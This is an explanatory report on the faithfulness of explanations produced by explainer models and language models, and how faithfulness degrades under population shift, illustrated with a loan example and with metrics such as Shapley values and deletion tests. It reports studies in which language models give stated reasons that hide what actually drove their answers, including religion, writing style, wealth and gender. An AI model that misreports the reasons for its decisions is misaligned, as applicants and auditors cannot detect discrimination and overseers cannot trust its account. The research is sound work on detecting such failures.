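# Models trained to explain predictions, and whether their explanations stay faithful on new populations

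## Prediction models, explainers and changing populations

An explainer is a trained model, or a trained output of a larger model, that produces explanations of a prediction model's outputs. The prediction model takes an input, such as a medical scan or a job application, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or a decision to interview. Engineers build explainers because many prediction models are neural networks, which compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. *Faithful and Useful Explanations by Large Language Models* (Lyu, 2024) compares two scam detectors that miss the same fraudulent message. One is a neural network, which has no branches to inspect. The other is a decision tree, so a programmer can trace the miss through its branches and may find that none of them checks for gift cards.

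Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the prediction model's output. An explainer that is faithful for the people in its training data may be less faithful for people who arrive later, even if the prediction model still works well.

Suppose a lender uses a prediction model *f* to decide on loan applications. The input *x* is an application, which gives the applicant's income, debts, years in the current job and payment history, and perhaps includes a short letter. The output is "approve" or "refuse". The explainer *e* takes the same application, often together with *f*'s output, and returns a reason, such as "refused because the debt-to-income ratio is too high", meaning that monthly debt payments take too large a share of monthly income. The applicant may then spend a year paying off debts. If *f* refused the application because of the postcode, paying off debts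 will not get the loan approved, and an auditor who reads the same reason will miss a possible case of discrimination.

### Three ways to pair a model with an explainer

The lender can finish training *f*, freeze it, and then fit a separate explainer to its behavior. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) introduced one such explainer, FastSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. These values come from game theory and divide credit for an output among the features. A feature's value is its average effect on the output when it is added to every possible subset of the other features. Computing this exactly is infeasible for inputs with many features. One of the paper's datasets describes companies by 96 features, which have more than 10²⁸ subsets. FastSHAP instead trains a network on many inputs, hiding random subsets of features and penalizing the network when its scores for the visible ones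 don't add up to the change in output. The trained network can then explain a new input in a single pass. KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per explanation to reach the same accuracy on three of the paper's datasets. A network like FastSHAP's, which does most of the computation during training so that each new explanation takes little, is called an amortized explainer.

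Alternatively, the lender can train the explainer and prediction model jointly. The explainer selects a few fields of the application, the prediction model receives only those fields, and both are trained to predict repayment. This does not guarantee faithful explanations, because the choice of fields can itself carry information about the answer. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, a joint method of this type, to classify handwritten digits from one selected pixel per image, and it reached 96% accuracy. No single pixel holds enough information about a digit for that accuracy. The explainer identified the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the position of the pixel it selected.

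In a loan model, the trick needs only two fields. The explainer selects "years at address" for everyone it would refuse and "telephone type" for everyone it would approve, and the prediction model learns to respond to which field is visible, whatever the field contains. The refused applicant then reads that years at address decided the outcome. Jethani and colleagues prove that training leads to this result under fairly mild conditions. If the input fully determines the answer, there are no more possible answers than features, and training penalizes each extra selection, then the best solution selects at most one feature. Their remedy is to train the prediction model on randomly chosen subsets of features, so that it can't learn to infer the answer from which features are visible.

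In the third arrangement, one model produces both the answer and the explanation. Large language models do this whenever a user asks them to justify an answer, and the result is called a self-explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates these systems by whether the answer or the explanation comes first. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. A model that explains first can use its explanation when it answers, but doesn't have to. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a language model writes out steps before its answer, follows this second order.

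Researchers disagree about how much it helps to have the same model produce both the prediction and the explanation. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, point out that the same weights produce both, so the explanation could in principle draw on everything that led to the answer. They see little evidence that it does, and they blame training on example explanations written by people, who can't see the model's workings. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are more skeptical that such access is possible even in principle. They argue that a language model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no record of that process to consult. Either way, the possibility of access seems a weak reason to trust the explanations, because training that rewards resemblance to human explanations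 doesn't reward the model for using whatever access it has.

### The forms an explanation takes

Feature scores assign a number to each part of the input. The refused applicant's scores might be −0.31 for debt-to-income ratio, −0.08 for payment history and +0.05 for income, where a negative score counts toward refusal. Selected text, also called a rationale, is the part of the input offered as the reason, such as a sentence in the applicant's letter about two missed payments. Sun notes that highlighting single words loses the relations between parts of a text, so some methods instead score pairs of words or phrases, such as "overtime" in one sentence and "ended in March" in another.

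A free-text explanation gives a reason in ordinary sentences, which makes it the easiest form to read. It is also the hardest to check. A researcher can delete a highlighted phrase from the application and see whether the decision changes, but can't do this with a sentence that *e* wrote, because it was never in the application. Unlike a list of scores over fixed fields, free text can also bring in considerations that appear nowhere in the input.

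The last form describes activations, the vectors of numbers that a neural network computes at each layer for each piece of input. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then label the directions, so an explanation of a refusal might be that the direction labelled "irregular income" was strongly active.

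### A convincing reason that is false of the model

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that it must be kept separate from faithfulness. Their example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations, is close to the subject of this report. The generator is trained to produce what a person would say, so its explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training ties them to the prediction model.

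In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 the role of a loan officer and showed it pairs of synthetic applications that differed in one attribute. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model refused one application and approved the other, but neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Both discussed the debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in each application. The model treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the refusal, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. An applicant who saw only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

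A single pair is weak evidence because language models can give different answers to the same input on different runs. But across 2,500 applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often, far more than chance would explain. When the two decisions in a pair differed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor. Another language model wrote the altered applications, and some edits may have changed more than religion, though the researchers screened for this. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions and leave open whether a given shift is unfair.

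A stated reason can leave out a cause and still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether self-explanations help other models predict the explaining model's behavior on related inputs, a property called simulatability. They helped for every model in the study, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is consistent with the religion result. Debt-to-income ratio may well determine most of the loan model's decisions. A reason that cites it would then help predict most decisions, while giving a false account of those that religion changed.

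Human approval cannot show which applications those are. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. Improvements in users' decisions are also poor evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would perform better, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to compare the explanation with the prediction model's behavior or its internal computation.

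### Why an explainer can fail where the model does not

An explainer is a learned function with its own training data. Jethani and colleagues prove that FastSHAP, given enough data and a flexible enough network, outputs exact Shapley values, but the proof covers only inputs from the distribution FastSHAP was trained on. Suppose the lender fitted *e* to applications from salaried employees, and then self-employed people, whose incomes swing from month to month, begin to apply. The scores *e* gives their applications are extrapolations, because training never penalized errors on such applications.

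The prediction model may still work well on the same people, perhaps because it was trained on broader data. Its task also tolerates larger errors. If *f* refuses a loan whenever its estimate of the risk of default exceeds 0.5, an estimate of 0.7 still gives the correct decision when the right estimate is 0.8. The explainer has to divide that estimate among a dozen fields, and an error of the same size can put the wrong field at the top of the list.

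Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, report that models can make correct predictions with unreliable explanations on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source or range than the training data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study explainers that read a model's activations. They find that these explainers fail because new inputs, such as text in another language, move the activations into directions that the explainer's dictionary covers badly. Realigning the dictionary without changing the language model improved faithfulness at least as much as fully retraining the explainer on the new inputs, which is good evidence that the explainer was at fault.

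Explanations can still be unfaithful on new populations when the predictor and explainer are trained jointly. Madsen and colleagues warn that an explainer may be unfaithful on out-of-distribution inputs even when its training has removed the hidden code. Models that explain their own predictions probably have the same problem, because giving a reason is a separate skill from giving an answer, learned from its own training examples, and one can carry over to new inputs without the other.

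Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary across regions of the input space. On that view, a faithfulness score applies to the mix of inputs on which it was measured. The lender's score for *e* applies to salaried applicants, and the score can differ for another mix of people even if neither model changes.

### Four changes

Population shift is any difference between the inputs or users an explainer was trained for and those it has in deployment. Two kinds of shift are changes in the data, and they often coincide with an update to the prediction model. A change in who reads the explanations is a separate kind of shift.

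**The mix of applicants changes.** In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, more self-employed people may apply, but a self-employed person with a given record is exactly as likely to repay as before. Lenders routinely watch for this shift. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), for example, measures how far income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio move over time. This type of change threatens faithfulness most directly because it gives *e* unfamiliar inputs.

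**In concept shift, the relation between features and repayment changes.** For example, after interest rates rise, a debt-to-income ratio that used to be safe now often ends in default. If *f* and *e* are both frozen and the same sort of people apply, the decisions and reasons stay the same, and the reasons are as faithful as before. But *f* has become less accurate, so a faithful explanation now correctly describes an outdated rule.

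Concept shift is also harder to notice, because a lender learns who repaid only months or years later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) finds that monitors built to detect changed inputs cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Once the outcomes are known, validators can look for concept shift by elimination. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests how much of a fall in a credit model's ability to separate good borrowers from bad can be explained by the changed mix of applicants. It attributes the rest to the model, which is consistent with concept shift.

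**The lender updates the model.** A separate explainer fitted to the old *f* now describes a model that is no longer in use. Similar accuracy before and after the update doesn't show that the old explanations still apply, because models that predict about equally well can give substantially different explanations, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. Retraining in response to a concept shift can therefore restore accuracy but make the explanations unfaithful, unless the lender also refits the explainer. When one model produces both the decision and the explanation, the update changes both, but it doesn't guarantee that the new explanation is faithful to the new decision.

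**New people read the explanations.** Whether an explanation is true of *f* doesn't depend on who reads it, but its plausibility and usefulness do. In a medical example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, technical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor sees flawed reasoning in the same text. Similarly, an experienced underwriter who reads "debt-to-income ratio too high" can check the file and notice that the ratio is ordinary, but a first-time borrower may not know what an ordinary ratio is.

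New users can bring two of these changes at once, because they send different inputs and also read the explanations differently. Suppose the lender launches a phone app and attracts younger applicants, many of whom write casually or in a second language. Arcuschin and colleagues found that two versions of Google's Gemma 3 model approved loan applications 3 to 5 percentage points more often when the writing was formal or showed proficient English, and that the stated reasoning seldom cited either factor. The new applicants would then differ from earlier ones in ways that the explanations seldom mention, and they may also be less able to notice the omission. If they understand the lender's decisions poorly, the lender cannot tell from that alone whether the explanations became less faithful or the readers less able to use them. To separate the two causes, the lender could show explanations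 of the new applications to experienced readers, and explanations of the old applications to the new applicants.

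## How faithfulness is measured

To find out whether an explainer is less faithful for new applicants, the lender needs a score it can compute for both old and new applicants. Researchers produce such scores in four main ways. They can check whether inputs with the same explanation get the same output, delete the words an explanation highlights and measure how the output changes, ask an observer to predict the model's answers given the explanation, or change a fact in the input and compare the effect on the output with what the explanation implies. All four methods can give a bad explanation a good score, and deletion tests can be most misleading on unfamiliar inputs.

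### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines consistency and sufficiency for explanations that state a property of the input. In its example, a classifier labels landscape photographs by habitat. Suppose it labels one photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". The explanation is consistent if other photographs given the same explanation also get the label "savannah". It is sufficient if every photograph containing a zebra gets that label, even if the explainer cited something else in the photograph, such as a baobab tree.

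Both are probabilities. Let μ be the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use, and draw *x′* at random from μ. For an input *x*:

consistency(*x*) = Pr( *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x′*) = *e*(*x*) )

sufficiency(*x*) = Pr( *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*) is true of *x′* )

The explainer's overall score is its average score over inputs drawn from μ. The table below shows this calculation for six equally likely loan applicants, whose applications contain other fields that affect the decision.

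| Applicant | Debt ratio | Work | Decision | Explanation | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | salaried | refuse | high debt ratio | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | high | self-employed | refuse | high debt ratio | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | high | salaried | approve | salaried | 1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | low | salaried | approve | salaried | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | low | self-employed | approve | self-employed | 1/2 | 1/3 |
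| 6 | low | self-employed | refuse | self-employed | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Applicants 5 and 6 have the explanation "self-employed", and the lender approved one of them, so consistency for applicant 5 is 1/2. Three applicants are self-employed (2, 5 and 6), and the lender approved only one, so sufficiency for applicant 5 is 1/3. Averaged over all six applicants, consistency is 0.83 and sufficiency is 0.61.

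If applicants like 5 and 6 become twice as common, consistency falls to 0.75 and sufficiency to 0.58. Dasgupta and colleagues found similar differences between populations in census records, and they advise against deploying an explainer without checking it on the target population.

Consistency measures how much an explanation reveals about the model's output, not whether it shows why the model produced that output. The explainer that selects "years at address" for every refusal and "telephone type" for every approval is perfectly consistent, because anyone who knows the code can tell the decision from the explanation. It would fail on sufficiency, since approved applications also have a "years at address" field. Exact Shapley values are also perfectly consistent, because they add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs.

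In practice, the lender also has only a sample of applications, and it can check an explanation only if it occurs at least twice. Dasgupta and colleagues tried an explainer that highlights every word of a movie review. Its true scores are perfect, but no review occurred twice, so both estimates were 0. They prove that when explanations never repeat, no finite sample is enough to distinguish an explainer with perfect scores from one that scores 0.5.

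Lists of numerical scores and free-text reasons rarely repeat exactly, so the evaluator has to group similar ones. How to group them is a judgment call that can greatly change the measured consistency. For Shapley values on a bank marketing dataset, estimated consistency was 0.03 without grouping and ranged from 0.38 to 0.93 across five grouping methods.

### Deletion tests

If an explanation highlights words, a researcher can delete them and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models, define two scores of this kind. One has the name "sufficiency" too, but here it means a drop in the model's confidence and has nothing to do with the probability above. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to its original answer, and let *r* be the highlighted words:

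comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(*r* alone)

Suppose *f* predicts a 0.90 probability of refusal from an applicant's letter, and the explainer highlights a sentence about two missed payments. Removing that sentence lowers the probability to 0.35, while keeping only that sentence gives 0.80. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.55 (0.90 − 0.35) and sufficiency is 0.10 (0.90 − 0.80). Both are good scores, because high comprehensiveness means the highlighted words mattered to the prediction, and low sufficiency means they were nearly enough to produce it by themselves.

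Explainers that score every word don't set a cutoff for which words count as the explanation, so DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. On movie reviews, random word scores, their baseline, gave a comprehensiveness of 0.06. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, reached 0.19. Attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of the text, reached 0.13. They were therefore less faithful than LIME by this test, although they agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence.

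Redundant text can make the test misleading. If the letter mentions the missed payments twice, deleting either sentence may change nothing, and the model will appear to have ignored both. Deletion scores can also disagree. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the explanations that flip a decision with the fewest deletions can have the worst sufficiency scores. Sun uses a version that counts how often the answer changes. It needs no probabilities, but it would miss a fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.55 that left the answer unchanged. None of these tests suits free-text explanations.

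### Predicting the model's answer to a related case

Researchers can still test a free-text explanation by checking whether it helps an observer, called a simulator, predict the model's answers. The simulator, which may be a person or another model, sees an input, the model's answer, and a counterfactual (a changed version of the input). It then predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.

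gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

normalized gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The normalized version is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves. It is 1 if the explanation makes the simulator perfect, 0 if the explanation doesn't help, and negative if the explanation makes the simulator worse.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies this to 18 language models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with five language models as simulators. The questions all have two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon quit, or which way a car should steer in a moral dilemma. Each of seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of a question and a counterfactual. For the six datasets of personal records, the researchers used real records that differed from the original in at most two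 features as counterfactuals, which avoids the impossible patients and other unrealistic cases that automated editing can produce.

For Qwen 3 32B, the simulators were right 71.2% of the time without the explanation and 81.4% with it. That is a gain of 10.3 points out of a possible 28.8, or a normalized gain of 35.6%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the normalized gain from 11.0% to 36.5%.

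Part of the gain from explanations reflects the simulators rather than faithfulness. Without explanations, they predicted far too often that the model's answer would change. The simulator gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the model had kept its answer, and explanations cut this to 18%. The two strongest simulators made fewer such mistakes and gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. People may gain a different amount.

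The researchers also swapped each explanation for one written by a model from another family to justify the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so most of the benefit came from a sensible account of the answer, which another family's model could supply. Models' own explanations had a small advantage, between 1.7 and 4.3 points, in all five families. This is some evidence against the view of Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to what produced their answers.

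Normalized gain also varied widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, and Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. With the genders reversed, it chose to swerve into the men. All five simulators had relied on the stated principle and wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would let the car drive on. Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of explanations misled every simulator in this way.

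### Comparing measured causes with stated ones

A low gain does not identify which part of an explanation was false. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measure each possible cause separately. A language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the wealth of the people involved, and then rewrites the question with one concept removed or altered. The model under study answers every version 50 times. This yields two numbers for each concept *C*:

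causal effect = average over the changed versions of KL( answers to the changed version ‖ answers to the original )

implied effect = share of explanations that cite *C* as an influence

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the concepts in a question. It is near 1 when the model cites the concepts that matter most and leaves out those that don't.

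In one question about a bake sale, a low-income man was asking for help with the measurements while a rich man was checking the oven temperature. The model has to identify who is generally incompetent or answer "undetermined". Each cell in the table gives the causal effect, then the implied effect.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.55 |
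| What they had signed up for | 0.04, 0.02 | 0.03, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28, 0.02 | 0.64, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.10 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

The men's wealth affected GPT-4o's answer most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected the answer. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. But when the researchers removed the mention of wealth, leaving the question just as ambiguous, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to answer when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this.

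A correlation over only three concepts is unreliable. GPT-4o's would be −0.50 if computed directly from the table. The published −0.34 comes from a statistical model that also uses information from the other questions, and its 90% interval still runs from −0.92 to 0.28. Claude gets a score of 0.45 even though all three of its causal effects round to 0.03, which left almost nothing for its explanations to track.

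Over 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with widely overlapping intervals. But GPT-3.5 hid social bias more often than GPT-4o, which is arguably a worse failing than a low score. For this reason, Matton and colleagues care at least as much about which concepts go unmentioned as about the overall score. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were lower, from 0.30 to 0.50. In one case, Claude never cited the patient's mental state on arrival, which affected its answer most, but always cited the vital signs, which had much less effect.

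The method's weak point is the rewriting. Changing one concept at a time misses effects that depend on two concepts together, and some concepts can't sensibly change alone. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the method produced medically inconsistent patient records when applied to breast cancer data. Comparing real records avoids this problem, but when they differ in two features, it is impossible to tell which one changed the answer.

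*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes Phi-CCT, a comparison that takes less computation. The evaluator inserts text into each input and records, as yes or no, whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted text. The score is the correlation between these two values across the dataset. For each insertion, the two values either match or don't, and developers can also use that result as a training reward.

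### Deletion creates unfamiliar inputs

A letter with half its words missing is unlike anything in a loan model's training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use an extreme case to explain why this matters. A language model is trained to label single words as positive or negative, and a word's importance is then tested by replacing it with a special "mask" symbol. The model now sees only the symbol, which never occurred in its training. Both its output and the word's importance score therefore depend mostly on accidents such as the random initial values of its weights.

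Hase and colleagues accept that the score is accurate, because the replacement did change this model's output. They object that people take an importance score to show what the model learned to treat as evidence, and a score that depends on the starting weights doesn't show that.

One way to get models used to missing words is to train them on each full input and on a copy that keeps only 5% to 50% of its words, with the same correct answer. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on inputs with missing words.

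Training the model on fragments also changed the deletion scores. The researchers searched at random for the best explanation of each prediction, and on a dataset of yes-or-no reading questions, the comprehensiveness of these explanations fell from 56 to 32 on a 100-point scale. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores, since a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme with inputs it has never learned to handle. This is probably right, but a model trained on fragments may also have learned to rely less on any particular word, which would lower the score for a legitimate reason. The remedy also requires retraining, so it can't help an auditor evaluate a model already in use.

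### Deletion scores on new kinds of text

If deletion scores depend on how a model handles strange inputs, they may not be comparable between populations. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested this on two groups of three datasets. The first group has single sentences from movie reviews (SST), whole movie reviews (IMDB) and reviews of local businesses (Yelp). The second has Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT, an early language model, to judge the sentiment of one dataset, then tested it on that dataset and the other two in its group.

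The researchers scored words with five methods. Two use attention weights, either alone or multiplied by their gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each weight. The other three, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift, trace the output back to the words in different ways. The researchers also tested random scores. They rescaled both deletion scores so that higher is always better, whereas in ERASER lower sufficiency is better.

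Explanations were expected to become less faithful on new domains, but in many cases their faithfulness scores went up. For the model trained on Yelp, the table shows the scores of two explanation methods, the random baseline scores, and the difference between each method and its baseline.

| Tested on | DeepLift, comprehensiveness | Random | Lead | Scaled attention, sufficiency | Random | Lead |
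|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

A deletion score depends both on how well the explainer selected words and on how much the model's confidence changes when *any* words are deleted. Random deletion gives an estimate of the second, which is why Chrysostomou and Aletras want it reported alongside every score on new data. DeepLift's scores improve on both new domains, for example, but random deletion's scores improve by exactly as much, so DeepLift's lead over random deletion doesn't change. On SST, the sufficiency of scaled attention rises from 0.32 to 0.45 while its lead falls by more than half. Some methods do worse than random deletion, which had a comprehensiveness of 0.27 when a model was trained on musical instruments and tested on pantry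 goods, compared with 0.22 for plain attention and 0.25 for DeepLift. Only scaled attention beat random deletion everywhere.

Comparison with a random baseline can also turn an apparent loss of faithfulness into a gain. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, trained models on the same datasets to resist small changes to their inputs and to ignore unimportant words. For the model trained on SST and tested on Yelp, the sufficiency of scaled attention fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Random scores fell further, from 0.32 to 0.24, so scaled attention's lead over them grew. Still, a random baseline doesn't remove the problem that Hase and colleagues found. Deleting words by attention score and deleting them at random both produce unfamiliar text, and the model may react differently to each.

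Researchers can also avoid deletion tests by using a model that selects some words and predicts from those alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras treat such models as faithful by design, so they measured only how accurate the models remain on new domains. HardKuma trains the selector and the predictor jointly. In 9 of 12 out-of-domain tests, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a similar model that reads the full text. FRESH trains a predictor on words picked by one of the five scoring methods. It matched its full-text counterpart in 5 of the 12 tests, and only when scaled attention or DeepLift picked the words.

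These results are encouraging about accuracy, though the failures can be large. HardKuma trained on Yelp scored 73 on IMDB, against 85 for the full-text model. The results are weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a selector can encode the answer in its choice of words, as the digit experiment showed. Selectors also retain patterns from their training data when applied to new domains. On the same SST sentences, the selector trained on SST kept 57% of the words, while the one trained on Yelp kept 14%.

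### Models whose answers vary from run to run

Every measure so far compares a model's outputs on two inputs, which is a problem for language models because their answers can vary even when the input doesn't. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) points out that a different random seed can produce a different word and therefore a different explanation. It suggests explaining the whole range of probable outputs instead of a single sampled output.

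Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They cite randomness and sensitivity to wording, since removing a comma can change an answer. They add that a language model may still answer from general knowledge after an evaluator deletes the relevant words, refuse to answer questions about mangled text, or react to hidden patterns in synthetic text.

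The best reply to the objection about randomness is to measure its effect, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* did some months before the objection appeared. It ran two models repeatedly on every counterfactual and computed the score of an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. This score is a ceiling that no explanation could help a simulator exceed. For Qwen 3 32B, the ceiling was a normalized gain of 77.8% and the measured gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the ceiling was 91.0% and the measured gain was 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

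Matton and colleagues handle randomness differently. They measure a causal effect by comparing two distributions of 50 answers each, so one stray answer makes little difference. The objection still holds for a test that runs each input only once, as a simple version of Phi-CCT would.

The other complaints have partial answers. Qwen 3 32B had normalized gains between 26% and 30% across three wordings of the prompt, a difference small enough to be chance, although the wordings differed in the role they assigned the model and not in trivial details such as punctuation. Using real records avoids the problem of mangled and synthetic text. On general knowledge, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that if an answer stays the same after its stated reason is deleted, this can count as evidence that the reason was false.

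The tests are still usable despite this objection, but it changes how to run them on a new population. The ceiling comes from only two models and from questions with two possible answers, and it may differ for other applicants. If the lender's model gives inconsistent answers more often for self-employed people, simulators will predict it less well even if its explanations are as faithful as before. The lender would have to rerun the model on both groups and compare each group's score with that group's ceiling.

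## Explainers that score input features

Feature scores have an advantage over free-text reasons because researchers can define an exact right answer and measure an explainer's error against it. For Shapley values, a formula gives the right scores once the lender has decided what *f*'s output would be with some fields hidden. That decision depends on the population, so a change in applicants can change the right scores. It can also make a trained explainer extrapolate.

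### Learning Shapley values without computing them

Let *v*(*s*) be the model's estimate of the risk of default when only the fields in the subset *s* are visible. Suppose an application has two fields, debt ratio (1) and payment history (2), with these values:

*v*(none) = 0.2, *v*(1) = 0.6, *v*(2) = 0.3, *v*(both) = 0.9

Revealing the debt ratio first raises the risk by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6. Revealing it second raises the risk by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. The debt ratio's Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Payment history adds 0.1 if revealed first and 0.3 if revealed second, so its value is 0.2. The two scores add up to the total rise of 0.7. Because *v* is a risk here, positive scores count toward refusal.

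For *d* fields, the value of field *i* is

φᵢ = (1/*d*) × sum over subsets *s* without *i* of [ *v*(*s* with *i*) − *v*(*s*) ] ÷ C(*d*−1, |*s*|)

where |*s*| is the number of fields in *s* and C(*d*−1, |*s*|) is the number of subsets of that size that leave out *i*. The same values also solve a regression problem. They are the scores whose sums best match *v* over all subsets:

minimize the sum over *s* of *p*(*s*) × [ *v*(*s*) − *v*(none) − sum of φᵢ for *i* in *s* ]²

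subject to: all the φᵢ add up to *v*(all) − *v*(none)

The weight *p*(*s*) is proportional to (*d*−1) ÷ [ C(*d*, |*s*|) × |*s*| × (*d*−|*s*|) ], so it is largest for very small and very large subsets. With two fields, only the two single-field subsets enter the sum, and they have equal weight. The problem is then to minimize (0.4 − φ₁)² + (0.1 − φ₂)² with φ₁ + φ₂ = 0.7. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 would fit perfectly but fall 0.2 short of the required total, and splitting the shortfall equally gives 0.5 and 0.2 again.

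KernelSHAP solves this regression afresh for every application. FastSHAP replaces the φᵢ with the outputs of a network with weights θ and averages the same error over many applications:

loss(θ) = average over *x* and *s* of [ *v*ₓ(*s*) − *v*ₓ(none) − sum of φᵢ(*x*; θ) for *i* in *s* ]²

Here the training procedure draws *s* at random with probability *p*(*s*). The loss doesn't include the true Shapley values, so training doesn't require computing them.

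Each training step in the algorithm of Jethani and colleagues starts by sampling an application. Suppose it samples the one above, and the untrained network outputs 0.30 for the debt ratio and 0.10 for payment history. These sum to 0.40 instead of 0.70, so the algorithm adds half of the gap to each, which gives 0.45 and 0.25. It then samples a mask, say one that hides payment history, and queries *v*, which returns a 0.40 increase in risk from the debt ratio alone. The squared error is (0.40 − 0.45)² = 0.0025, and the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce it.

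This step moves the debt ratio's score down toward 0.4, away from the correct value of 0.5. The opposite mask, which hides the debt ratio, corrects for this. Under that mask, payment history should score 0.1, and because the total is fixed at 0.7, this pulls the debt ratio's score up toward 0.6. The error on that mask is larger (0.0225), so its pull is stronger. The two pulls balance at 0.5. Jethani and colleagues therefore sample each mask together with its opposite, which makes the updates less noisy.

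### What the speed costs

On four tabular datasets, even the best sampling method needed at least 200 model evaluations per explanation to match one pass of FastSHAP. The difference is much larger for images. The table gives times in minutes on two photograph datasets.

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 694 | 146 |
| Explaining 1,000 images: FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KernelSHAP | 454 | 1,090 |
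| GradCAM | 0.38 | 0.30 |

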